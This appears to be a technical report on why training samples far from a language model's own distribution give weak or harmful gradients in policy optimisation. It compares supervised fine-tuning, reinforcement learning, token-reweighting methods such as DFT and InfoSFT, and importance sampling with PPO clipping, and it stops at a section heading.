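# In-distribution training data for policy optimisation: why samples far from the model's own distribution give weak or harmful gradients

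## Policies, training samples and the distance between them

Policy optimisation is the stage of a language model's training in which an algorithm adjusts the model to make good answers more probable and bad answers less probable. It follows pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text in general. The algorithm needs sample answers. The model can write them itself, in which case a person, another model or an automatic check has to grade them. Alternatively, a human expert or a stronger model can write the answers, and the model being trained learns by imitating them.

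In experiments on mathematical reasoning, Zhou, Li and colleagues found in *ExPO* (2025) that expert demonstrations often did little to help policy optimisation, even though they are correct and a weak model's own answers to a hard problem mostly are not. They argued that a useful sample has to be one the model is fairly likely to produce. How far this holds depends on the exact definition of "likely to produce".

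### A language model as a policy

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever the answer contains so far, and a sampler draws the next token from those probabilities. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning from rewards, calls any rule for choosing actions a policy. A language model fits the description: the prompt plus the unfinished answer is the situation, and the next token is the action. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey of the field, write the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x as a product over its T tokens:

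$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\; \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, and y with the subscript "<T" denotes all the tokens before position T (likewise "<t" for any position t). A complete answer sampled this way is called a rollout.

The formula applies to any y, whether or not the model wrote it. Running a finished text through the model gives the probability it assigns, at each position, to the token that actually comes next. Every answer therefore has a probability under every policy.

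### Two ways to learn from an answer

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes answers as given and raises their log-probability token by token. Its loss for one answer is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Reinforcement learning has a different aim, which is to maximise the expected reward of the answers that the policy itself produces. For a reward such as 1 for a correct final result and 0 otherwise, the gradient of that objective, the policy gradient, is

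$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_{y} A(x,y)\; \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The sum covers every possible answer and weights each one by how often the policy gives it, so it is an average over the policy's own answers. The term ∇ log π is the direction in parameter space that makes the answer more probable. The advantage A scales the step along that direction, and its sign determines whether the answer becomes more or less probable. A is the answer's reward minus a baseline, usually the mean reward of the other answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model samples eight answers, two of them correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a correct answer, the other seven rewards average 1/7, so its advantage is about 0.86. For a wrong answer, they average 2/7, so its advantage is about −0.29. Subtracting the baseline makes the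 gradient estimate less noisy without changing its expected value, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common default for language models, samples a group of answers to each prompt. It gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It also clips the update, so a token stops contributing once its probability has risen by a set fraction if its advantage is positive, or fallen by a set fraction if its advantage is negative.

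Both formulas multiply the gradient of a log-probability by a weight, which is 1 for SFT. SFT averages this product over a dataset, whereas the policy gradient averages it over the policy's own output. The policy gradient formula is therefore no longer exact when it includes answers from another source. Importance weights can correct for this, but they add noise.

### On-policy and off-policy data

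On-policy data are answers sampled from the model as it is at the time of the update. Off-policy data are answers from any other source, whether a person, another model, or an earlier version of the same model. *On-Policy Distillation*, a research post from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses chess to illustrate the tradeoff. On-policy reinforcement learning is like playing games without a coach, where the only feedback is the result. Learning from a stronger model's answers is like watching a grandmaster make excellent moves in positions a novice rarely reaches.

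These terms are often used more loosely than their definitions suggest. In preference tuning, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, Lambert notes that "on-policy" often covers anything generated by the model's starting checkpoint, however much training has happened since. Even GRPO is not always strictly on-policy. An implementation may take several gradient steps on one batch of rollouts, and in large systems the copy of the model that generates text can lag behind the copy in training. Lambert therefore describes most such methods as on-policy in derivation and slightly off-policy in practice. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, differ only in using the term less strictly. They count the same methods as on-policy because the drift within one batch is minor, and conclude that reinforcement learning on language models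 is almost entirely on-policy today.

The related terms offline and online describe whether the dataset is fixed before training or keeps growing during it. Zhao and colleagues separate this from the question of where an answer comes from.

### Measuring how far off an answer is

An answer's origin is a label. Its probability under the current policy is a number, and most of the mechanisms that make distant data weak or harmful depend on the number. The raw product is awkward to compare, because it shrinks with every extra token. The usual remedy is to average the log-probability over the tokens. Exponentiating that average gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the T-th root of the whole answer's probability:

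$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/T}$$

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) uses this quantity to measure a model's confidence in an answer. Its main score averages over the graded answer alone, because four-fifths of the generated tokens were formatting and a longer explanatory field.

Averaging makes the numbers readable, but it also makes large differences look small. Take two answers of 1,000 tokens to the same prompt, one with a geometric mean of 0.9 and the other with 0.8. Their average log-probabilities are −0.105 and −0.223 per token, in natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat. The totals are

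$$0.9^{1000} \approx 10^{-46}, \qquad 0.8^{1000} \approx 10^{-97}, \qquad \left(\frac{0.9}{0.8}\right)^{1000} \approx 10^{51}$$

The first answer is about 10^51 times as probable as the second, a gap of roughly 118 nats. An answer's distance from the policy depends on how its probability compares with those of the answers the policy ordinarily gives. If those are near 0.9 per token, an answer at 0.8 is far away. Both totals are tiny, but a tiny total doesn't by itself indicate distance, because almost any long text has one.

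Sui (2026) measured gaps of that order in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*. Sui gave 28 models the beginnings of published short stories and had each model write a continuation the same length as the author's next sentence. The same model then scored both. The human sentence had about two to four times the negative log-probability per token of the model's own, depending on the model and the story collection. The ratio of 2.1 in the worked example is at the bottom of that range. Sui measured smaller gaps in other kinds of writing. The gap was wider for instruction-tuned and reasoning models, which are the kind people actually use, than for the base models they came from.

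To compare two whole distributions, the standard tool is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[\log P(y) - \log Q(y)\right]$$

The order of the distributions in a KL divergence matters because the first one supplies the samples. Suppose an expert picks token A or token B with probability 0.5 each, while the policy picks A 99% of the time and B 1%. Then KL(expert‖policy) is about 1.61 nats and KL(policy‖expert) about 0.64. If the policy's probability for B falls to one in ten thousand, KL(expert‖policy) rises to 3.91, and it grows without limit as B becomes rarer. KL(policy‖expert) rises only to 0.69, because samples from the policy almost never include the token on which the two disagree.

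SFT and reinforcement learning correspond to the two orders of the KL divergence. Lambert shows that SFT on expert answers minimises KL(expert‖policy), up to a constant that does not depend on the model. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving a reference model minimises KL(policy‖target), where the target is the reference model reweighted towards high-reward answers. SFT therefore penalises the policy most where the expert gives answers that the policy would not.

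### Author, age and probability

People who call an answer "off-policy" may mean that someone else wrote it, that the model wrote it some time ago, or that the current policy would hardly ever write it. These often go together, but not always.

Human-written text tends to have low probability under a policy. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of how well models grade mathematics, used a probe model to measure the likelihood of erroneous steps in solutions by real students and by language models. The average likelihood was 0.11 for the students' steps and 0.33 for the models', and probes from two other model families gave the same ordering. The comparison covers only mistakes, so it is weak evidence about expert work, but it suggests that another model's text can be much closer to a policy's distribution than a person's text is.

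Tokens that a model samples itself can still be unlikely under its own policy if it continues from an unfamiliar context. In *MOER*, Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a model the opening of an expert's reasoning and let it finish the solution. The model freshly sampled every token after the opening, but these tokens had substantially lower probability under the current policy than those in its ordinary rollouts, because the opening had led it into contexts it seldom reaches from the bare prompt. Earlier methods had classed such completions as on-policy. Zhong and colleagues treat them as off-policy, and they have the better case when judged by token probability, the measure that matters for the size of an update.

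Age, or staleness, is the number of updates since the model generated an answer. An answer from one update ago is usually about as probable under the current model as it was when generated. An answer from the start of a long training run may not be, and a rare success may have been improbable even when it was generated. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) took problems that a base model almost never solved in 512 attempts and sampled from that model until it produced a correct answer to each. They describe these answers as very off-policy and very improbable under the policy being trained, even though the base model generated all of them.

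A model's own rare success can be as far from the policy as someone else's text when distance is measured by how often the policy would produce it, but it is usually much nearer in total log-probability. Setlur and colleagues note that if each success takes at most R attempts, KL(successes‖base model) grows only as the logarithm of R. For a success rate of one in 10,000, that is about 9 nats over the entire answer, compared with the 118 nats that separate the two answers in the worked example. Spread over 1,000 tokens, 9 nats is less than 0.01 per token, which would be hard to see in an average. The improbability tends to be concentrated in a few decisive steps. When the researchers gave the model longer and longer openings of a correct solution, its accuracy stayed near zero until the opening included a key idea, such as the right lemma, and then jumped.

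In this report, an in-distribution sample is an answer whose probability under the current policy is typical of that policy's own answers, regardless of who wrote it or when. Zhou and colleagues use a relative definition, in which the more probable of two answers to a question is the more in-distribution. Both definitions apply to answers, but elsewhere the term often describes prompts or tasks. Lambert, for example, recounts an experiment in which a model learned an arithmetic card game with every face card worth 10 and then faced an "out-of-distribution" test with the jack, queen and king worth 11, 12 and 13. That test measures whether a skill carries over to new problems, and an answer to any of those problems can be in-distribution or not in the sense used here.

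### The argument in brief

The advice is to train on samples the model might itself have produced. High probability is not enough, because a model's habitual mistakes are also highly probable. Zhou and colleagues therefore also require the reasoning in a sample to make the correct final answer more likely than the model's current reasoning does.

There are two arguments against training on samples far from the policy's own distribution. The first is that they give weak gradients, because an answer the policy would almost never produce contributes little to expected reward, or contributes mostly noise. The second is that they give harmful gradients, which lower the quality of the model's answers or erase abilities it already had. Each argument needs its own evidence, because an update that is merely too small does no damage. The most obvious reason to use an expert's answers anyway is that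 they can expose a model to behaviour it would not yet reliably produce by itself, and Zhao and colleagues put this at the centre of their account of off-policy learning.

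## How a sample's probability sets its gradient

A correct answer that the policy would hardly ever give adds almost nothing to the reinforcement learning gradient, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same answer pushes the model towards it at close to full strength. Distant samples therefore give weak gradients in policy-gradient training but not in SFT, which has other problems. A model with only a few possible answers is enough to show this, because its gradients have exact formulas.

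### The gradient on the logits

For every possible next token, a language model computes a raw score, the logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. To keep the arithmetic short, treat complete answers as the options and give each answer i a logit of its own, z with subscript i:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

SFT on a training answer y follows the gradient of its log-probability, which is

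$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_y}{\partial z_i} = \mathbf{1}[i=y] - \pi_i$$

The indicator is 1 for the training answer and 0 for every other answer. SFT therefore raises the training answer's logit in proportion to 1 − π, where π is the policy's probability of giving that answer, and lowers each other answer's logit in proportion to that other answer's own probability. The size of the gradient on the training answer's logit is close to 0 when the policy nearly always gives that answer, and approaches but never exceeds 1 as the answer becomes rarer.

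Expected reward is J, the sum of each answer's probability times its reward r. Differentiating J in the same way gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = \sum_j r_j\, \pi_j \left(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - \pi_i\right) = \pi_i\,(r_i - J)$$

The bracket r − J is the advantage, with the policy's average reward as the baseline. The factor π in front is the share of the policy's samples that are answer i. An answer's effect on this gradient is therefore proportional to how often the policy produces it, however good the answer is.

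With two answers, one right with probability p and one wrong, the expected reward J equals p and its gradient on the right answer's logit is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at both p = 0.01 and p = 0.99. The small gradient is harmless near p = 0.99, where the policy has little left to learn, but near p = 0.01 it makes learning extremely slow. In steps of size 0.1 along the exact reward gradient, the policy needs about 66 steps to raise the right answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.5, about 540 from 0.01, and about 5,100 from 0.001. SFT on the right answer needs about 15, 28 and 40 steps from the same starting points. The number of steps grows roughly as 1/p for the reward gradient but only as the logarithm of 1/p for SFT, where p is the starting probability.

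### A rare expert answer among three

Suppose a policy gives a wrong answer A with probability 0.90 and a right answer B with probability 0.099. An expert has written a different right answer, C, which has probability 0.001 under the policy. The expected reward is 0.1.

| | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (right, expert's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| Reward gradient on the logits | −0.0900 | +0.0891 | +0.0009 |
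| SFT gradient on the logits, training on C | −0.900 | −0.099 | +0.999 |
| Change in probability after a small SFT step of size η | −0.073η | +0.071η | +0.002η |

B and C earn the same reward, but the reward gradient on C is about a hundredth of that on B. These figures are averages over everything the policy might sample. In a real run with eight rollouts per prompt, C appears in about one group in 125. The update from that group is large, and the other 124 contain no information about C.

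SFT on C pushes its logit by +0.999, about 1,100 times as hard as the reward gradient does. The effect on probabilities is less direct. If g stands for the vector of pushes on the logits, a small step changes the probabilities at the rate

$$\frac{d\pi_i}{d\eta} = \pi_i \Big(g_i - \sum_j \pi_j\, g_j\Big)$$

a relation that Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, write in matrix form. An answer gains probability if its push is above the probability-weighted average push, and it gains in proportion to the probability it already had. The average here is −0.819, because A holds 90% of the probability and has a push of −0.900. B's push of −0.099 is well above that average. So B's probability rises by 0.071η even though its logit falls, while C, starting from almost nothing, rises by only 0.002η.

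One step of training on C therefore does no harm in this table, and most of its benefit comes from making B more likely. This is partly luck, because SFT on C moves probability from the leading answer mostly to the runner-up, whether or not the runner-up is correct. If B were wrong, the same step would raise expected reward by 0.002η instead of 0.073η.

If the step is repeated with η = 0.1, B's probability rises to about 0.31 after about thirty steps but is back below its starting value by the eightieth. C's probability passes one half after about fifty steps. Expected reward rises throughout, so the only harm in fitting C completely is that the policy loses B, a correct answer it had found by itself. A real model can lose more, because its answers share parameters and run to hundreds of tokens.

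In the table, each answer has its own logit, so training on one question leaves every other question alone. A neural network computes all its logits from the same parameters. Up to a constant, Li and colleagues give the effect of one update on the logits at position t as

$$\Delta z_t \approx \eta \sum_s K_t K_s^{\top} \left(e_{y_s} - \pi_s\right)$$

The sum runs over all training positions s. The bracket is the SFT push at position s, where e is the vector with 1 at the training token and 0 elsewhere. K is the matrix of derivatives of a position's logits with respect to the parameters. Every push in the batch can therefore affect other positions, and the formula doesn't fix the direction of the effect. An SFT step on C can lower the probability of the right answer to an unrelated question. Since rare tokens have the largest pushes, they can also cause the largest side effects.

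Length is a separate problem because an expert solution is usually improbable at many tokens at once. Suppose 50 of its tokens have a probability of 0.01 each, and training raises each of them to 0.5. The policy would still produce all 50 only about once in 10^15 attempts, even though training has changed its behaviour at every one of those tokens.

### Why steps towards rare answers raise entropy

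In the three-answer table, entropy starts at 0.33 nats. A single large SFT step on C, with η = 1, raises it to 0.53. B's probability roughly doubles to 0.196 and C's rises to only 0.006, so the policy is less certain but still almost never gives C.

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) use this mechanism to explain a failure they saw in reinforcement learning. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems it could rarely or never solve. GRPO's clipping is especially restrictive for rare tokens. With a limit of 20%, the cut-off for a token with probability 0.001 is 0.0012. They raised the upper limit so that the model could learn more from its rare successes. The number of problems it could solve hardly increased, and entropy grew until its exploration was effectively random.

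Qu and colleagues argue that one or a few gradient steps can't move enough probability onto a rare correct answer, but do lower the model's confidence in the tokens it used to choose. This flattens the next-token distribution, and the effect grows over many updates. They add that the tokens that gain the most probability are often words like "Wait" and "maybe", after which the next token is especially uncertain. By their analysis, wrong answers sampled from an older version of the policy also raise entropy, but they did not run an experiment to separate the causes. They note that entropy would not have grown if the updates had either fitted the rare answer fully or left it alone. The same pattern appears in the table, where entropy climbs to nearly 1.1 nats after about forty repeated steps on C, close to the maximum for three answers, then falls as C takes over.

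Fu, Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied SFT to full-size models in *SRFT* (2025). When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on worked solutions, entropy rose briefly and then declined steadily. When they applied SFT after reinforcement learning, which had left the policy almost deterministic, entropy rose sharply, and average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 49.4% to 37.4%. SFT lowers the logits of all tokens except the training token, but it does not always lower their probabilities, as B shows. Fu and colleagues infer from the gradient that it always does, which would not explain the initial rise in entropy they measured.

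### Supervised fine-tuning as a weighted policy gradient

A different way to compare the two gradients is to write SFT in the form of reinforcement learning. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, express the gradient for an expert answer y* as an average over the policy's own samples. With the prompt and the parameters left out of the notation, it reads

$$\nabla \log \pi(y^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{r(y)}{\pi(y)}\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\right]$$

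The identity is exact, so SFT can be read as a policy gradient whose reward r is 1 for reproducing the expert's answer word for word and 0 otherwise, multiplied by a weight of 1/π. That weight is 1,000 for C. Wu and colleagues argue that the weight makes updates too large when the expert's answer is improbable, which destabilises training and leads to overfitting.

Taken literally, the argument overstates the effect. The policy would sample C once in 1,000 draws, which exactly cancels the weight of 1,000 and leaves a push of 0.999 on C's logit. An expert answer with probability 0.1 would have a weight of 10 and a push of 0.9, so a hundredfold difference in the weight changes the push by 11%. Li and colleagues also object that the sampling probability cancels 1/π in expectation and that the gradient on the logits stays bounded. The weight fairly describes how SFT differs from reinforcement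 learning, but it adds nothing to the ordinary SFT gradient.

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), the remedy Wu and colleagues propose, changes the gradient by multiplying the loss by π and treating that factor as a constant when computing the gradient. Since π∇log π equals ∇π, the update follows the gradient of the answer's probability instead of its log-probability. In the three-answer example, DFT on C gives pushes of (−0.0009, −0.0001, +0.0010). These equal the reward gradient for a task where C is the only right answer, so a rare expert answer has as little effect under DFT as it would in reinforcement learning.

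In practice, Wu and colleagues apply the weight to each token separately:

$$L_{\text{DFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{sg}\left[\pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})\right] \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

where sg marks the factor that the gradient calculation holds constant. They had to, because the whole-answer version that the derivation calls for does not work. The probability of a full solution is so small that the loss almost vanishes, and a model trained that way scored 15.75% on average, against 15.92% before training. The token-level rule reached 31.58%. Its success is therefore an empirical finding that the derivation suggested but does not establish.

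The main experiments trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and tested them on five benchmarks, averaging over 16 sampled answers to each problem. DFT beat SFT on average with every model:

| Average accuracy (%) | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
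| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

SFT sometimes lowered scores on the harder benchmarks. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on OlympiadBench fell from 15.88% to 12.63% with SFT but rose to 27.08% with DFT. Li and colleagues found a similar gap in their own runs with that model, which scored 15.47% with SFT and 32.81% with DFT.

It is less clear that DFT does better because it protects the model from answers unlike its own. Wu and colleagues also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 140,000 correct answers it had sampled itself. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers gave 23.97% and DFT gave 35.43%, so DFT's advantage was about as large without expert text.

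Sharpening explains at least part of the gain. DFT maximises the average probability of the training tokens across a dataset. That average is linear in the policy's probabilities, so it is highest when the policy puts all its probability on the most common continuation. If 60% of the training solutions continue one way from a given point and 40% another, SFT's optimum matches those proportions, whereas DFT's always chooses the majority continuation. Hu, Zhou and colleagues prove a corresponding limit in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026), assuming that each training step runs to its optimum. They also found that DFT moved further from the starting model in KL divergence than SFT did, although DFT's small weights on unfamiliar tokens might suggest the opposite.

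When answers are sampled at random, a sharper policy has an advantage because it is less likely to pick a bad token by chance. In *InfoSFT*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage by taking the most probable token at every step. On the MATH500 benchmark, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model then scored 61.6% after SFT and 59.2% after DFT. DFT still led with the 7-billion-parameter version, 65.4% to 53.4%, but trailed with LLaMA-3.1-8B, 15.5% to 24.0%. With eight sampled attempts per problem, SFT solved more problems than DFT on all three models. DFT does improve single-sample accuracy, but much of the gain comes from reduced randomness, and the model loses some of the correct answers it could otherwise reach.

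### Rare tokens that carry new knowledge

An expert's token may be improbable because the model has something to learn from it. DFT multiplies each token's gradient by its probability π, so it suppresses unfamiliar facts as well as clumsy phrases. Wu and colleagues saw this on Natural Questions, a set of factual queries, where SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62% and DFT lowered it to 30.14%.

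Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, tested the objection more directly and found that DFT taught models almost nothing about facts that were new to them. They assembled 1,176 facts of housing law about which a 9-billion-parameter model had no confident belief, and measured how well it separated true from false answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The model scored 0.560 before training, 0.652 after SFT and 0.529 after DFT. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores were 0.507, 0.630 and 0.515.

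Whether low probability signals new content seems to depend on the subject. In *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded the probability that a 70-billion-parameter model gave to each token of published biomedical papers. Names of biomedical entities accounted for 12.5% of the improbable tokens scattered among probable ones, and 60.9% of those that came in long runs. In a collection of mathematics solutions, the corresponding shares were 3.0% and 3.2%. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that the tokens with the lowest probability after DFT on mathematics were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let". Suppressing tokens like these does little harm compared with suppressing the name of a gene.

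Tang and colleagues' method, Balanced Fine-Tuning (BFT), therefore weights each token by its probability divided by the average probability of the about 256 tokens around it, capped at 1. A token with a probability of 0.10 gets a weight of 0.115 if the surrounding tokens average 0.87, and 0.50 if they average 0.20. A second factor gives more weight to whole samples that contain a difficult stretch. In a test of whether a chemical raises, lowers or does not affect a gene's activity in cancer cells, the 70-billion-parameter model got 40% right before training, 49% after DFT, 56% after SFT and 70% after BFT. Further training with GRPO raised the BFT model's score to 74% and lowered the scores of the other two.

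Sabbaghi and colleagues start from a different question: how far should a single expert answer move the policy? The expert might have written many other correct answers, so the target should be the probability that the expert gives to this one, which is usually below 1. For an update that stays close to the starting policy, they show that the best push is the difference between the log-odds of the answer under the expert and under the model. The expert's probabilities are unknown, so InfoSFT replaces them with a constant average, 0.93 by default. Its weight on a token of probability q is

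$$w(q) = q\,\big[\operatorname{logit}(0.93) - \operatorname{logit}(q)\big]_+, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The subscript + means that negative values become 0. The weight peaks at a probability of about 0.57. The table gives all four methods' token weights at the three probabilities from the earlier example.

| Token weight at probability | 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
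| SFT | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DFT | 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.90 |
| BFT, surroundings averaging 0.87 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 1 |
| BFT, surroundings averaging 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 1 |
| InfoSFT | 0.009 | 0.47 | 0.35 |

InfoSFT beat both SFT and DFT on MATH500 with all three models, scoring 66.2%, 69.7% and 27.8%, and it avoided DFT's loss of diversity. But InfoSFT and BFT both give a token with probability 0.001 less than 1% of the weight that SFT gives it. This was a problem when Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a model on reasoning traces that open with a special marker the model would almost never write. The model never learned the format from DFT or InfoSFT. On a set of competition problems, it scored 43.7% before training, 38.1% after DFT, 47.5% after InfoSFT and 52.4% after plain SFT. On a harder competition, the best results came from one pass of SFT, which made the new tokens probable, followed by one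 pass of InfoSFT.

Other variants also favour probable tokens but measure probability differently. *PriFT* (2026) computes the token weights with a frozen copy of the pretrained model, so that training can't reinforce its own sharpening. Hu and colleagues also use a frozen copy but give it the correct final answer first. A step that is unlikely given the question alone can then get a high weight if it is likely given the answer as well. Hu and colleagues report that the method outperforms SFT and earlier weighting schemes in mathematics and programming.

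Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, discount improbable answers more heavily than DFT does. They compare each answer's average negative log-probability with the others in its batch and reduce the weight of any answer that is less probable than average. At their default setting, an answer two standard deviations worse than average keeps 13.5% of its DFT weight. They reason that such answers add variance to the gradient without adding much to its average direction, and they report gains over DFT in mathematics. However, their method worsens the problem with new knowledge, because it discounts solutions full of unfamiliar facts. To avoid losing those solutions altogether, it can replace a small share of the worst-fitting ones with answers the model writes itself.

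All these rules estimate a token's value from a model's probabilities, whereas Heimann and Jacob use the token's role in the text. In their legal data, citations made up 81% of the SFT loss and the answers to be learned only 5%, so they gave answers, citations and connecting prose equal shares of the loss. The score on new housing-law facts rose from 0.652 with SFT to 0.760, and the model still recalled the citations. However, someone has to label the roles. When they grouped tokens without labels, for instance by how surprising each was to the original model, they recovered at most a third of the gain.

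## Reweighting samples drawn from another policy

Importance sampling estimates the current policy's gradient from answers generated by another policy. It multiplies each answer's contribution by an importance weight, so that the weighted average has the same expected value as an average over the current policy's answers. But for long answers, this estimate is so noisy that practical algorithms replace the exact weight with an approximation.

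### What the weight corrects

Let μ be the policy that produced the answers and π the current policy. For any quantity f that depends on the answer,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[f(y)] = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}[w(y)\,f(y)], \qquad w(y) = \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}$$

Suppose a model can give only two answers, one right and one wrong. An earlier version was right 10% of the time, and the current version is right 20% of the time. A right answer from the earlier version gets a weight of 2, and a wrong one gets 0.89. The weighted share of right answers is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which is the current version's accuracy.

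The identity holds only if μ gives some probability to every answer that contributes to the average under π, because no weight can account for an answer that μ never produces. A language model gives every token a positive probability, but many samplers discard the least likely tokens and so break this condition. Even when the condition holds, a batch of 512 answers will almost certainly not contain one that μ produces once in a million attempts.

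We can't compute the weight for a human expert's solution because we don't know how likely the human was to write it. If the expert is another model, we can compute the weight, but it is usually tiny. In the three-answer example, the policy gives the rare correct answer C with probability 0.001. If an expert model gives C half the time, C's weight is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. With an advantage of 0.9, C then contributes 0.5 × 0.002 × 0.9 = 0.0009 to the average gradient, the same as its entry in the reward gradient. Correct weighting therefore gives C as little influence on average as it had when the policy generated the samples. To learn more from C, the model has to follow a gradient whose average differs from the policy gradient.

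### Why the variance grows with length

The weight of a whole answer is a product of token ratios:

$$w(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} w_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Small differences at each token compound, so a few answers can end up with nearly all the weight in a batch. The effective sample size (ESS) measures this concentration:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

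Four answers with equal weights have an effective sample size (ESS) of 4. If one has a weight of 8 and the others 0.1 each, the ESS is 1.08. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stable Asynchrony* that the variance of the gradient estimate is roughly the variance of one answer's gradient divided by the ESS, if weights and gradients are only weakly related.

A simplified model shows how fast the ESS falls. Assume that the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ = 0.05, so that a typical token's probability has changed by about 5%. For the weights to average 1, as they must, the mean log-ratio has to be −σ²/2. The mean squared weight is then exp(Tσ²), and the ESS as a share of a large batch is

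$$\frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{B} \approx e^{-T\sigma^2}$$

where B is the number of answers in the batch.

| Answer length (tokens) | ESS as share of batch | Median weight | Answers with weight above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 0.88 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 0.29 | 21% |
| 4,000 | 0.005% | 0.007 | 6% |

A batch of 512 answers has an ESS of about 42 when each answer is 1,000 tokens long. At 4,000 tokens, a single answer typically dominates the batch. To keep the ESS at half the batch size at that length, σ would have to be about 0.013. Real log-ratios are not independent, and if those within an answer tend to move in the same direction, the ESS falls even faster.

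Long answers can reduce the effective sample size even without any delay, because the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters. Huang and colleagues recorded an on-policy ESS of 100% of the batch for mathematics answers of up to 2,048 tokens, but only 55% in a tool-using task with answers of up to 12,288 tokens. In the simplified model, a σ of 0.007 would cause that loss at the maximum length.

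### What clipping removes

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that GRPO adapts, uses each token's own ratio in place of the product and limits how much the policy can gain by changing it. For one token with advantage A, it maximises

$$L_t = \min\left(w_t A,\; \mathrm{clip}(w_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\right)$$

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the limits with the nearer limit, and ε is often 0.2. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) work through the cases and show that the gradient is either zero or w_t A times the gradient of the token's log-probability. The table shows this multiplier for advantages of +1 and −1.

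| Advantage | Ratio | Multiplier on the log-probability gradient |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | too high, e.g. 5 | 0 |
| +1 | too low, e.g. 0.1 | +0.1 (faint) |
| −1 | too low, e.g. 0.1 | 0 |
| −1 | too high, e.g. 5 | −5 (large) |

Clipping removes the gradient only when the policy has moved in the direction that the advantage favours. When the policy has moved in the opposite direction, the ratio still multiplies the gradient.

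When a correct solution comes from a source that gives it much higher probability than the current policy does, many of its tokens have low ratios. These ratios shrink the gradient, so PPO barely learns from those tokens, and loosening the clipping limits would not help. Tokens in bad answers have large ratios if the current policy now gives them much higher probability than the source did, and the basic objective does not limit how much these ratios multiply the gradient. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026), a study of delayed training, uses a common safeguard, a second limit that removes the gradient for ratios above 10.

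Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, when every ratio is 1. In later updates, it does not strictly limit the ratios. Once a token's ratio passes the clipping limit, its own sample stops pushing it further, but updates on other tokens can still do so because they change the same parameters.

### Less variance in exchange for bias

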